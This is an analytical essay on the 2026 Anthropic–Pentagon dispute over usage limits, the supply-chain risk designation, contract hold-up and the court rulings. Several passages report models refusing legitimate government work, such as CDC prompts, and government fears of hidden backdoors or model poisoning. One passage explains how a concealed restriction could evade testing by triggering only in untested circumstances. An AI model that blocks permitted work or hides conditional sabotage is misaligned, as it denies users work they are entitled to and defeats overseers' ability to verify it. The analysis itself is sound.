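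In the Pentagon memo justifying the designation, Emil Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for its own public relations. A refusal that attracted civilian customers would cost the company less than it appeared to, so it would be weaker evidence of a sincere safety concern. But the dispute also led more than a hundred corporate customers to contact Anthropic with doubts about the consequences of being associated with it.

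### Paying for an exception

Offering to pay for the contested use should be the clearest test. If the military offers 50, an opportunist that would lose 20 by allowing the use gains 30 by accepting, while a principled developer that would lose 200 declines. To protect its reputation with other customers, an opportunist might decline too, but it gives up 30 each time.

In its account of the facts, the court described months of emails about safety and contract language, but no demand from Anthropic for payment in return for lifting the bans and no offer of payment from the Pentagon. Anthropic's behavior is consistent with a principled refusal, but it was never offered payment to lift the bans, which would have been the most informative test.

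The test creates a problem for principled developers in an emergency. Suppose the emergency raises the value of the contested use from 50 to 500. The developer would lose 200 by granting a waiver, so the two sides together would gain 300. A developer that can never grant a waiver would still block the use, and the public would suffer if the use would have stopped an attack. If the developer instead asks for 200 to cover its loss, it looks the same as an opportunist that asks for 200 but would lose only 20. The military would pay up to 500, so an opportunist can charge the most when a waiver is most useful.

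A developer can avoid suspicion by granting waivers for free, but it will do so willingly only where its reasons for the limit don't apply. A developer that bans autonomous weapons because they might kill civilians may see little harm in a system that shoots down missiles over the sea. But if it decides case by case, the commander must ask for permission, which is what the military objected to. If the developer writes exceptions into the contract, the commander doesn't have to ask in those cases, but still has to ask in any that nobody foresaw.

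*Aligning Anthropic*, a post on the blog Strange Loop Canon, says this is roughly where Anthropic went wrong. By its account, the department asked whether it could use Claude to defend against an incoming missile, and Amodei replied that they would work it out. He later offered to exempt missile defense. The post objects that anyone could come up with a dozen more such cases, and that exempting them one at a time is a bad way to write a contract. The ban on mass surveillance has a similar problem, because people disagree widely about what the term means. The post acknowledges that these accounts of the talks are unproven, and says the dispute was probably mostly a clash of personalities.

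On this reading, Anthropic's two limits were not narrow, since even short phrases can cover many situations. Another incident supports this reading. An Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to one of the Pentagon's software vendors. Michael complained that the existing contract clearly permitted the use, and Amodei assured the department that Anthropic had no objection. According to the court, the record does not show whether the executive was worried about ethics, the law or the model's ability to do the job.

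Vague limits are still weak evidence of opportunism in this case. An opportunist profits from vagueness by demanding something in return for exceptions, and Anthropic seems to have offered the missile defense exception without asking for anything. The reported exchanges are consistent with a company that was sincere about its principles but had not worked out how they applied. A commander might find this only slightly reassuring, because a sincere developer that is unsure of its own limits can delay an operation as badly as an opportunist can. But the problem may have been fixable. Amodei's January email explained the proposed limits in detail, and on March 4, after the designation, Michael wrote that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on contract language.

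### What holds a developer to its limits

A limit is more useful to everyone if it stays the same. The military needs to know that the developer will not add bans once the software is in place, and people who want the existing bans need to know that it will not drop them for a large enough contract. Both would like something that binds the developer's future executives.

Being bound is also a bargaining advantage, so claims to be bound call for some caution. A car salesman who says that head office forbids discounts may be telling the truth or may want a higher price. Thomas Schelling argued in the 1950s that a negotiator can gain by being visibly unable to concede. A constraint is more convincing if it existed before the negotiation and the buyer can inspect it.

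Anyone can read a published policy, and critics will notice if the company weakens it. But the company can generally rewrite it for future contracts, as Google did when it abandoned its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Anthropic gave the military a more permissive policy than it gave its commercial customers, and later agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions. Publishing a policy makes it embarrassing to weaken, but a company under enough financial pressure may weaken it anyway.

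Anthropic's legal form gives its directors more freedom to refuse profitable work. The company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed before its stock market listing, says the company must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing, says this status protects the board from lawsuits by investors who think it has put safety ahead of profit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warns that the status could also lead some investors to value the stock less.

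Directors who dropped both bans to win a contract could probably rely on the same protection, because courts generally defer to the board's judgment about how to balance competing interests. The stated purpose does not mention weapons or surveillance.

Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, professors who study company structure, argue in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026) that a controversial contract is harder for Anthropic to justify than for OpenAI. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI can spend some of the company's profits on charity, so OpenAI can present a Pentagon deal as a way to fund good works. Anthropic exists mainly to build safe AI and cannot easily make that argument. This explanation is plausible but accounts for a small part of the story at most, because OpenAI named the same two limits and Anthropic dropped most of its own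 restrictions without changing its structure.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and choose four of its seven directors. Investors cannot vote out those four if the company turns down a contract. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. If executives dropped a limit on the model's use, the trustees could advise against it or eventually replace directors, but by then the military might already be using the model without the limit. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the law professor Kevin Frazier, who calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

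Others can also overrule the trustees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explained that the original design let a large enough majority of stockholders amend the trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would grow over time. A paper that Fortune (2026) described in June treated the investors' power to end the trust as a kill switch. Eldar and Ørberg think investors would use such a power only in extreme circumstances. The trust agreement was not public as of early October, according to loops's LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026). An outsider such as a military procurement office therefore could not read it to check how firmly the trust was protected. Mowshowitz concludes from the later filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks the trust looks more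 like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

The founders' voting share offers stronger protection against investors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters. Issuing more stock does not dilute it, and the founders keep it even if they give away most of their wealth, as they have pledged to do. They can therefore refuse or accept a contract even if every outside shareholder objects. The share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days. If the founders cannot reach a majority among themselves, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's, which gives investors more influence.

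Anthropic issued this share for its listing in November 2026, so it does not explain the refusal in February. The company also has not been public long enough to show how it behaves when a refusal lowers its share price. Shareholders who cannot outvote the founders can still sell, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money or pay staff in stock. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. With that much cash, it can afford to lose a defense contract, but it will need very large revenues to meet its commitments. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) urges investors to find out whether the authority to pause a model's release would remain in place if the company missed a revenue target. A military could ask the same about a usage limit.

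Staff can also hold executives to a promise by threatening to leave, since a company cannot quickly replace the people who train its models. After OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, a staff revolt and pressure from investors brought him back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. But the staff and the investors wanted the same thing. Employees who own stock would face a harder choice if a safety limit lowered its price. During the 2026 dispute, 38 employees of major AI companies told the court that the government's penalties could silence professional debate about AI risks, but an employee risks much less by signing a legal brief than by resigning.

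## The military's fear of being cut off

A commander who thinks a developer is sincere still has to plan for a refusal. Staff officers decide well before an operation how many analysts they need and how quickly a target has to pass from detection to decision. If they count on software to do the work of fifty analysts, those analysts will be busy elsewhere when the software stops. The commander could keep them on standby, but then the software would save very little.

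A developer is also likely to refuse when the military is doing something unusual and violent, and has little time to find another tool. A planning office that loses its software in peacetime can go back to slower methods, but a command that loses it while aircraft are over hostile territory may not get the crews back.

The numerical example has so far assumed that a halt only returns the military to its fallback of 30. Suppose instead that a halt in mid-operation leaves it with a loss of 200, so that its result drops by 300, from 100 to −200. At a price of 15, with the contested use excluded, the military's expected net return is 45 − 300h, where h is the chance of a halt. This return falls to the fallback of 30 when h = 15/300, or 5 percent. Under the earlier assumption, the military could tolerate a chance of about 21 percent. A military can therefore have good reason to turn a supplier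 down over a risk that an ordinary business customer would accept.

Judges have given this danger some weight. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to suspend the supply-chain risk designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the department secures "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". Some critics of the designation also accept part of the military's case. An analysis in the legal publication Lawfare found serious legal problems with what Hegseth and Trump did, but also found that Claude posed "concerning vendor reliability issues" from the government's perspective.

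### Michael's account

At a technology conference in Washington on March 3, 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, explained why the military's AI contracts had alarmed him. Stone reported for Reuters that Michael had been reading the terms on which AI companies supplied some of the military's most sensitive commands, including those responsible for air operations over Iran, China and South America. He said these agreements, signed under the Biden administration, contained dozens of restrictions. One barred planning an operation that might lead to "kinetics", or explosions. If an operator broke the terms, he said, the model could "just stop in the middle of an operation".

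Michael did not name the supplier, but Claude was the only model on the department's classified systems at the time of his review. His description is hard to reconcile with the account of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which described a policy that by January 2026 allowed even offensive cyber operations. He may have been counting restrictions that Anthropic gave up in the negotiations. A ban on planning any operation that could involve explosions would have been a strong reason to renegotiate, but it does not explain why the talks broke down over the two limits that remained.

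The Anthropic executive's question about Claude's part in a military operation added to Michael's concern. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports in the court record that linked this exchange to the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to those reports, Anthropic had raised its concerns with Palantir, a defense software company. Michael took the exchange as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software, but Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

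The incident is weak evidence that Anthropic could interfere with an operation. In Stone's account, the executive asked whether the military had used the software, and a company able to monitor its model's use would not have needed to ask. Michael identified nothing Anthropic did to stop the use. But a planner could reasonably take the question as a warning, since a company with doubts about one raid might refuse to support another.

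On March 2, the day before the conference, Michael had described his fears in a four-page memo, which became the government's only written analysis in support of the designation. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the military had crossed one of its limits. He also warned that the model could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors (secret ways into a system). He argued that the risk had been manageable at first but became unacceptable during the negotiations, as Anthropic insisted on limits stricter than the law, sought what he called an approval role in operations, and grew hostile in the press.

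Michael wrote the memo one business day after Hegseth announced the designation, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. Both facts are reasons to look closely at the technical claims, though they don't make his fears wrong. He did not explain how Anthropic could reach a model on a classified network.

He later traced the "approval role" to real-time calls for exceptions, which he said Anthropic's leaders proposed at a meeting on December 4, 2025. The California court understood this as an offer by Anthropic to relax its limits in particular cases. Both descriptions can be accurate. Under a ban with no exceptions, the commander knows not to call and plans without the model. Case-by-case exceptions make the model useful in more situations, but the commander doesn't learn whether it is available until the emergency has begun. Even a company that always agrees needs time to answer, so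 its permission to intercept a missile could come too late.

### Control after delivery

A developer's power to stop a model depends mainly on whose computers it runs on. On the Pentagon's classified systems, Claude is a fixed copy outside Anthropic's reach. The copy does not change through use, so Michael's worry about gradual degradation applies only to new versions. Axios reported in April that Anthropic had told the D.C. Circuit it had no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon has deployed. Only the department and the companies that run its servers can turn the model off.

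Those companies may be a weak point in the military's access. If a contractor let the military break the usage policy, Anthropic could try to cancel their agreement or ask a court to enforce it, and the contractor might then have to withdraw the model. This would take much longer than switching the model off directly, and the military would have warning. Michael's remark about a model that stops after a breach of the terms makes more sense as a description of this legal risk than of the software.

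A developer has far more power when it serves the model from a cloud that it controls. The military's software sends each request over a network to the developer's system. The developer can switch to a different version, suspend an account or stop answering, and it can usually keep a record of the requests. Access to an AI service can end quickly, as it did at some civilian agencies in 2026, although those agencies ended it themselves. After Trump's order of February 27, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury removed it within about a week.

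Filters give the developer finer control. A developer that runs them, as OpenAI does for classified work, can block one request and allow the rest, and can tighten the rules without training a new model. The military must therefore worry about unexpected gaps as well as a complete halt. For example, the system might answer ninety questions about a convoy and block the next one. The filter might also block a request that both the developer and the military would have allowed.

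| Setup | Who can change how it behaves | Who can see the requests | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed copy on a classified network | The developer, but only by training a new version that the military then chooses to install | The military and the companies that run its servers | The military and the companies that run its servers |
| Model served from the developer's cloud | The developer, by switching versions | The developer, unless the system is designed to prevent it | The developer, the cloud provider or the military |
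| Cloud service with filters the developer runs | The developer, by switching versions or changing the filters | The developer's filters, and its staff if the system keeps records they can read | The developer, for one request or for all of them, as well as the cloud provider and the military |

A contract can forbid a developer from using these powers, but the military then has to rely on the developer's promise and on the courts. A fixed copy takes most of these powers away from the developer.

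### What the two courts found

The California court found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model. The government offered no evidence to the contrary, and its argument changed during the case. On March 17 Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access to deployed models was not the department's "true concern". They argued instead that Anthropic might secretly train unwanted behavior into a future version, which they called model poisoning.

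The D.C. Circuit's majority was more worried about the model itself. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it "on more than one occasion" from performing tasks that government users requested. He added that the dispute over the overseas operation had left the department uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed. He concluded that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to prevent it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

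The two courts' findings of fact conflict less than the outcomes of their cases. The California court described what Anthropic can do to a model after handing it over, while the D.C. Circuit described what Anthropic builds into the model beforehand. A model can be completely out of its developer's reach and still refuse a request because of how the developer trained it. The courts also applied different statutes, and according to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower statute.

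The government's lawyers in California repeatedly cited prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that the commercial version of Claude refused in 2025. Safeguards designed for the general public can block legitimate work at a specialized agency, because a question about a dangerous virus that looks suspicious from an anonymous user may be routine for an epidemiologist. Nothing in the court record suggests that the CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the restrictions maliciously or even negligently.

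This episode supports the D.C. Circuit's point that built-in restrictions can block legitimate government work, and users may not find out until it happens. It is poor evidence for the fear of a cut-off, because the CDC lost some answers but kept the service, and it was not using Claude Gov. Anthropic's head of public sector told the California court that, apart from the negotiations over limits on use, the company had heard only praise from government customers about Claude's performance. That is the company's own account, and customers who are satisfied overall may still run into refusals.

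The repair at the CDC also took some time. In an email to the Pentagon during the negotiations, Anthropic described the problem as "almost resolved". A similar repair on a classified network could take much longer, because the department would have to test and install a new model. A fixed copy best protects the military against a deliberate cut-off, but it also makes an accidental refusal hardest to correct.

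The courts differed more sharply over whether testing can show that a new version is trustworthy. Before each version goes into use, the department and cloud providers give it prompts that imitate real work, then compare its answers with those of other models and people. The California court saw no evidence that such tests would miss a harmful change. The appeals judges heard the opposite argument in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said that Claude might contain restrictions the government didn't know about, and Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box".

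If a model gets through n test prompts without a wrongful refusal, the testers can be 95 percent confident that its true rate of such refusals is below about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without one, the limit is about one in a thousand, so a military that sent the model 10,000 requests during an operation could still expect as many as ten. This limit applies only if the test prompts resemble the requests made in the operation. A developer that wanted to hide a restriction could make it depend on circumstances the testers were unlikely to try, so testing protects a military much better against ordinary refusals than against sabotage.

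But any supplier of such models could attempt sabotage, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models. The black-box argument is therefore a reason not to depend on any single model, including the ones that replaced Claude. Anthropic differed in that it had openly named uses it would not support. The D.C. Circuit's majority thought this made the department's fear reasonable, while the California court saw no reason to expect sabotage from a company that had argued its position publicly.

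The evidence on sabotage supports the California court. Michael said the department was auditing its Anthropic software for malicious changes, and the government did not claim to have found any. The D.C. Circuit's concern about ordinary reliability is better founded, because a commander whose request the model refuses is in the same position whether or not Anthropic meant harm.

### The difficulty of replacing Claude

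The government's timetable suggests that losing Claude suddenly would have hurt the department. On March 5 its chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and Hegseth had already said that Anthropic would continue its services for up to six months. The department was therefore willing to keep using a model that Michael had just called a "black box controlled by a hostile party", a contradiction Anthropic pointed out in court. The department probably thought that removing Claude at once would be more dangerous than keeping it for a few months.

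Others replaced Claude more easily. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. A command that has connected a model to classified databases has made a much larger specific investment in it than an office that uses a chatbot to summarize documents.

When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he said the department had many other vendors to choose from. This was true of the market as a whole, but it had not been true of the classified systems at the time of Michael's review. A rival's model is of little use during an operation if it still needs security approval and connections to the right databases. The military's fallback therefore depends on how soon it can have another model running and how good that model is.

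The original 180 days ended on September 1. The official whom Vincent quoted estimated that about two weeks later, roughly a tenth of the department's classified AI work had still not moved off Claude. The lawsuit may explain some of the delay. On March 26, the California court blocked the government's measures against Anthropic, although it left the department free to change suppliers.

In late October, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins 2026) said it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. It also said the military was relying more on OpenAI's models and struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. The news reports it cites for this struggle are from March, when the transition had barely begun and military users were complaining that it would not be easy. The September estimate is better evidence of how much work has moved, but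 it does not show whether the new models do the work as well or how much the change cost.

The military can keep some of its investment when it changes models. The Maven Smart System, for example, includes language models from several companies, and the military can replace one model and keep the rest of the system. But as Toh and Mullins point out, Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military. Being able to swap models easily would weaken Anthropic's bargaining position but not Palantir's. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and maintain such systems, starting with the data, and to accept that this will be expensive and inefficient at first.

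### Losing the next version

A military that has a fixed copy will eventually want a better one, so Anthropic's point that it had no kill switch did not satisfy the D.C. Circuit. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's reply that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber".

Losing the next version is less damaging at first than losing service. In the numerical example, a halt immediately takes the military from 100 to 30. If the developer instead withholds a new version worth 120, the military keeps the 100 from its existing copy and misses out on 20. If the two sides split the gain from an agreement equally, the developer could charge 10 for the new version, compared with 35 for ending a halt. The military can also prepare a rival developer's model while the old one keeps working.

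The disadvantage grows with time. Suppose the rival's model starts at 30 and gains 20 with each generation, reaching 50, 70, 90 and then 110. The old copy would remain the military's best available model for three generations, and the military would switch at the fourth. Until then, it would be using an aging model, possibly against an opponent with a current one. If new models came out every few months, this might last about a year.

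These figures assume that the military is allowed to keep using the old copy after the relationship ends. If the license ends with the contract, a military that respects it has to turn the model off, even though the developer has no way to reach that copy, and loses the full 70. Before planning an operation, a commander therefore needs to know both whether the developer can cut off the model and whether the license allows the military to keep using it.

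The government's behavior after the designation suggests that it still wanted Anthropic's newer models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would make its Mythos model available for defensive cybersecurity work. According to news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of Defense, began deploying Mythos around the same time. Weeks earlier, the department had ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products.

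The department decides when to install a new version, so it can keep the old one if tests turn up a problem, but it has much less control over whether a developer will offer a new version. At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its models without the two limits. An order like that might get the military an existing model, but it would be a poor way to get a company's researchers to do their best work on the next one.

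## The developer's fear that the state will rewrite the bargain

When a private customer breaks a contract, the supplier can sue under laws that the customer did not write. A state that buys an AI model also makes the law, employs the officials who enforce it, and grants the security clearances its supplier needs. It can accept a developer's limits on use when it signs, and later press the developer to remove them with powers that no other customer has. By then the developer cannot recover the money it has spent adapting its model.

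These powers also hurt the state, because suppliers that expect it to misuse them will charge more or stay away. Economic historians have studied this problem in loans to kings. A lender is in much the same position as a developer, since both hand over something valuable first and then depend on how the state behaves.

### English kings and their lenders

The Stuart kings of seventeenth-century England were often short of money and forced wealthy subjects to lend to them, then repaid late or not at all, as Douglass North and Barry Weingast describe in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). Charles I seized bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London, and in 1672 Charles II suspended payment on much of his debt. A creditor who went to court might face a judge whom the king could dismiss.

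According to North and Weingast, a ruler can make promises believable by building a record of keeping them, or by accepting rules that are hard to break. They doubted that a good record would be enough, because a king fighting for survival cares more about this year's money than about the terms of future loans. A wartime defense secretary may care just as little about a developer's future cooperation.

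After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation and the crown lost its power over judges. The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to almost £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to about 3 percent in the 1730s. North and Weingast concluded that the crown could borrow more because it could no longer easily default. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh questioned this in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006). They found that borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades after the revolution, apparently because lenders took a long time to trust the new rules.

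The United States has the institutions that North and Weingast thought important, including independent courts and a legislature that controls spending. Its courts enforce contracts against the government, but they allow it to avoid its obligations in several ways.

### Ways out of a US government contract

The simplest way for the state to rewrite the bargain is termination for convenience, which means canceling a contract even though the supplier is not at fault. The government normally pays for the work already done, plus a reasonable profit on it, but not the profit the supplier expected to make on the rest. A private customer that canceled without a right to do so would usually owe that expected profit too. In 1963 the Court of Claims read a termination clause into an Army housing contract that lacked one, because procurement regulations required the clause. Those regulations do not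 govern Other Transaction agreements, where the right to terminate depends on what the parties wrote.

The same court set a limit in *Torncello v. United States* (1982). The Navy had promised a company its pest-control work at housing in San Diego, then gave the work to another provider whose lower price it had known about from the start. The court refused to excuse this as a termination for convenience. Under the leading opinion, the government could terminate for convenience only if circumstances had changed since the signing, because a government that could escape any promise at will would have promised nothing.

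The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in such cases, narrowed this protection in *Krygoski Construction Co. v. United States* (1996). A contractor hired to demolish an abandoned airfield in Michigan had found far more asbestos than the government estimated, and the government ended the contract and sought new bids. The court upheld the termination and read *Torncello* as applying only when the government never meant to keep its promise. Other suppliers must show bad faith or a clear abuse of discretion, which is difficult because courts presume that officials act in good faith. A developer would probably lose if it challenged a termination on the ground that a new defense secretary wanted different terms.

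Many government contracts also have a changes clause, which lets an official order changes within the general scope of the work, such as a redesigned part or a new delivery date. The supplier must carry out the changes while the two sides settle the price. This clause is little help in removing a usage limit from a commercial license, because the standard clause for commercial purchases requires both sides to agree to any change. To get such a limit removed, the government has to persuade or pressure the developer.

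Under the sovereign acts doctrine, a government that is party to a contract does not have to pay the other party for harm it causes through "public and general" acts as a sovereign. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court applied this doctrine to deny compensation to a man who had bought silk from the Army. The government's railroad agency had stopped freight shipments of silk, and the price fell before his silk arrived.

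*United States v. Winstar* (1996) shows the doctrine's limits. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings institutions to take over failing ones by letting the buyers count an accounting asset called goodwill toward their required capital. Congress ended this treatment in 1989, which left some buyers short of capital, and regulators seized two of the three institutions in the case. The Supreme Court held the government liable by seven votes to two. Justice David Souter, writing for a plurality, explained that the government had agreed to bear the cost if the law changed, but had not promised to leave the law unchanged. He rejected the sovereign acts defense because Congress had largely been relieving the government of its own promises.

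The institutions could recover money but could not get the old rules back. Glendale Federal, one of the three, did not win its final award of $381 million until 2004, fifteen years after Congress changed the law.

A right to damages may not protect a limit on use. Suppose the military in the numerical example could gain 50 by breaking its contract and going ahead with the contested use. If a court would make it pay the developer's full loss of 200, the military has no reason to break the contract. If the court would award only the 10 that the developer spent on adaptation, the military still gains 40 and the developer loses 190. The developer would struggle to prove the full 200, since part of the loss may come from staff resignations or the executives' own belief that the use is wrong. A developer that sells through a prime contractor, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, is in an even weaker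 position because it has no contract with the government and generally cannot sue it for breach.

### European procurement law

Under the European Union's 2014 procurement directive, a public buyer generally must hold a new competition before it changes a contract substantially, unless the original contract clearly provided for the change. The rule exists mainly to protect rival bidders, but it also makes it harder for the buyer to demand a large concession after signing. National law determines what a supplier receives if its contract is canceled. In France, for example, a public authority can end a contract in the public interest, but it must normally compensate the supplier for lost profit as well as costs.

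The EU's defense procurement directive lets European governments exclude a supplier whose unreliability they consider a security risk, even on secret evidence, and the EU treaties let them set procurement rules aside to protect essential security interests. A developer is therefore better protected in Europe against a government rewriting its contract than against being excluded from the next one.

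### What a threat can extract

In the numerical example, the developer spends 10 on adaptation under a contract that pays 15 and bars the contested use. Suppose the state demands an end to the ban after the developer has spent the 10 but before the state has paid. If the developer agrees, it collects 15 but takes on an expected loss of 0.1 × 200 = 20, leaving it 5 worse off than if it walked away unpaid. The developer therefore refuses if the state can do nothing more than cancel the contract.

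The state can change this by adding a penalty, such as a ban on other government work. If the penalty is above 5, the developer loses less by giving up its refusal right. It then expects to lose 15 on the whole contract, including the 10 it has already spent. A developer that foresees this never signs, and the military gets 30 from its fallback instead of the 45 it would have had with the limit.

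A developer might accept a small risk of such a demand. If the chance is r, its expected return at a price of 15 is

5(1 − r) − 15r = 5 − 20r,

which reaches zero when r is 25 percent. A higher price can make up for a higher risk. At a 50 percent chance, the developer needs a price of 20 to break even, compared with 10 if it fully trusts the state. Taxpayers then pay more for the same model because the government's promise is unreliable, much as the English crown paid more to borrow.

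Termination law affects how large a penalty the state needs. The table ignores any profit the state pays on work already done.

| What a canceled developer receives | Penalty needed to make it give up the limit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | More than 5 |
| Its costs of 10 | More than 15 |
| Its costs and lost profit, 15 in all | More than 20 |

Courts can also weaken the threat. If the developer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a court will block a penalty of 20 before it does any harm, its expected loss is only 4. Even a developer that would receive nothing on cancellation would then refuse. The threat also gives the developer no reason to agree if it expects the same penalty either way.

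Making the threat is risky for the military as well. Continuing the contract is worth 100 − 15 = 85 to it, so losing the developer and switching to the fallback would leave it 55 worse off. If the developer gives in, the military gains a use with an expected value of only 5. The threat is therefore worth making only if the chance that the developer gives in is above 55/60, or about 92 percent. A government might still make it because it considers control of its weapons a matter of principle, or because it has a good replacement. If its fallback were worth 80, a chance of just over 50 percent would be enough. A developer that helps its customer prepare to switch therefore reduces the military's fear of hold-up but also makes it less risky for the state to threaten the developer.

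### From the July 2025 agreement to the ultimatum

When the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement in July 2025, the usage policy for defense work already contained the two disputed bans. The following month, Anthropic and the General Services Administration announced that Claude Gov would be available to all three branches of government. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, nobody at the Pentagon described Anthropic as a possible supply-chain risk until the dispute over the bans became public.

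The department first asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. This was a new deployment, so the department could fairly say it was negotiating a new deal rather than changing the old one. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions at this stage, before anyone had threatened it.

Hegseth's memo of January 9, 2026 went further by requiring the "any lawful use" standard in every contract for AI services, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". The same administration had made the July award, so a developer could not have protected itself by predicting the next election. The memo also strengthened the department's bargaining position, because its negotiators could now say they had no authority to accept a limit.

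Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and did not suggest that the model was unsafe or insecure. He then gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new standard. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

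The two threats imply contradictory views of Anthropic, since the Act is for companies that national defense needs and a designation is for companies that endanger it. Together they still put pressure on Anthropic, because the designation would make it expensive to walk away and the Act might make it impossible.

Whether the Act could have removed the limits is uncertain. The Commerce Department's rules generally let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government could have replied that Anthropic had different policies for different customers, and that defense needs should prevail. Hegseth did not use the Act, so no court had to decide. The Act can also apply to a company that has never sold to the military, so staying out of defense work doesn't remove this risk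 entirely. A military that relied on the Act might get a civilian model without the adaptation that made Claude Gov useful.

### The directives and designations

Amodei refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. The next day, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Defense Department had six months to phase it out.

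A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was ordering the designation and barring every contractor, supplier and partner of the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the ban would have stopped a cloud company with a Pentagon contract from hosting Claude for a hospital. The Justice Department later told the court that the designation was much narrower. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that, according to government lawyers, contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon and could even use it under a general license to write software for the Pentagon's national security systems.

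On March 3, Hegseth signed the formal designation, relying on 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Anthropic received notice the next day. In its opening brief to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic (2026) said that a formal determination dated March 3 did not reach it until March 19, ten days after it sued.

Negotiations continued throughout. On the morning of March 4, Michael sent Anthropic new contract language and said that the two sides were "very close" and that he was running out of time. In April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Anthropic's new Mythos model. The California court thought the government might well have "quietly made a deal with Anthropic after meting out its public punishment".

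These events fit the first half of the hold-up account. A customer demanded better terms after its supplier had adapted the product, and threatened a large penalty to get them. The second half does not fit, because Anthropic kept the two bans despite the threatened losses. Besides hoping that the courts would step in, it may have doubted that agreeing would end the matter. The government later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract permitted. The court took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped the penalties by accepting the terms.

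In the hold-up account, the state punishes the developer to obtain a contract term, but the court concluded that officials were punishing Anthropic for criticizing them in public. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the first explanation because it tied the penalty to the term. The February 27 announcements support the second because they came a day after Amodei's public statement and attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology. Both motives were probably present, but the difference matters in court because the Constitution protects a company's speech much more strongly than its bargaining position.

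### The ruling under § 3252

Anthropic had to sue in two courts on March 9 because Congress requires challenges under § 4713 to go directly to the D.C. Circuit. The company brought its other claims in the federal district court in San Francisco.

On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the agencies in the case from carrying out Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the § 3252 designation while the lawsuit continued. The injunction restored the situation before the announcements, so the department could still stop using Claude by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency suspension of her order. The appeals court later paused the case at both sides' request to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

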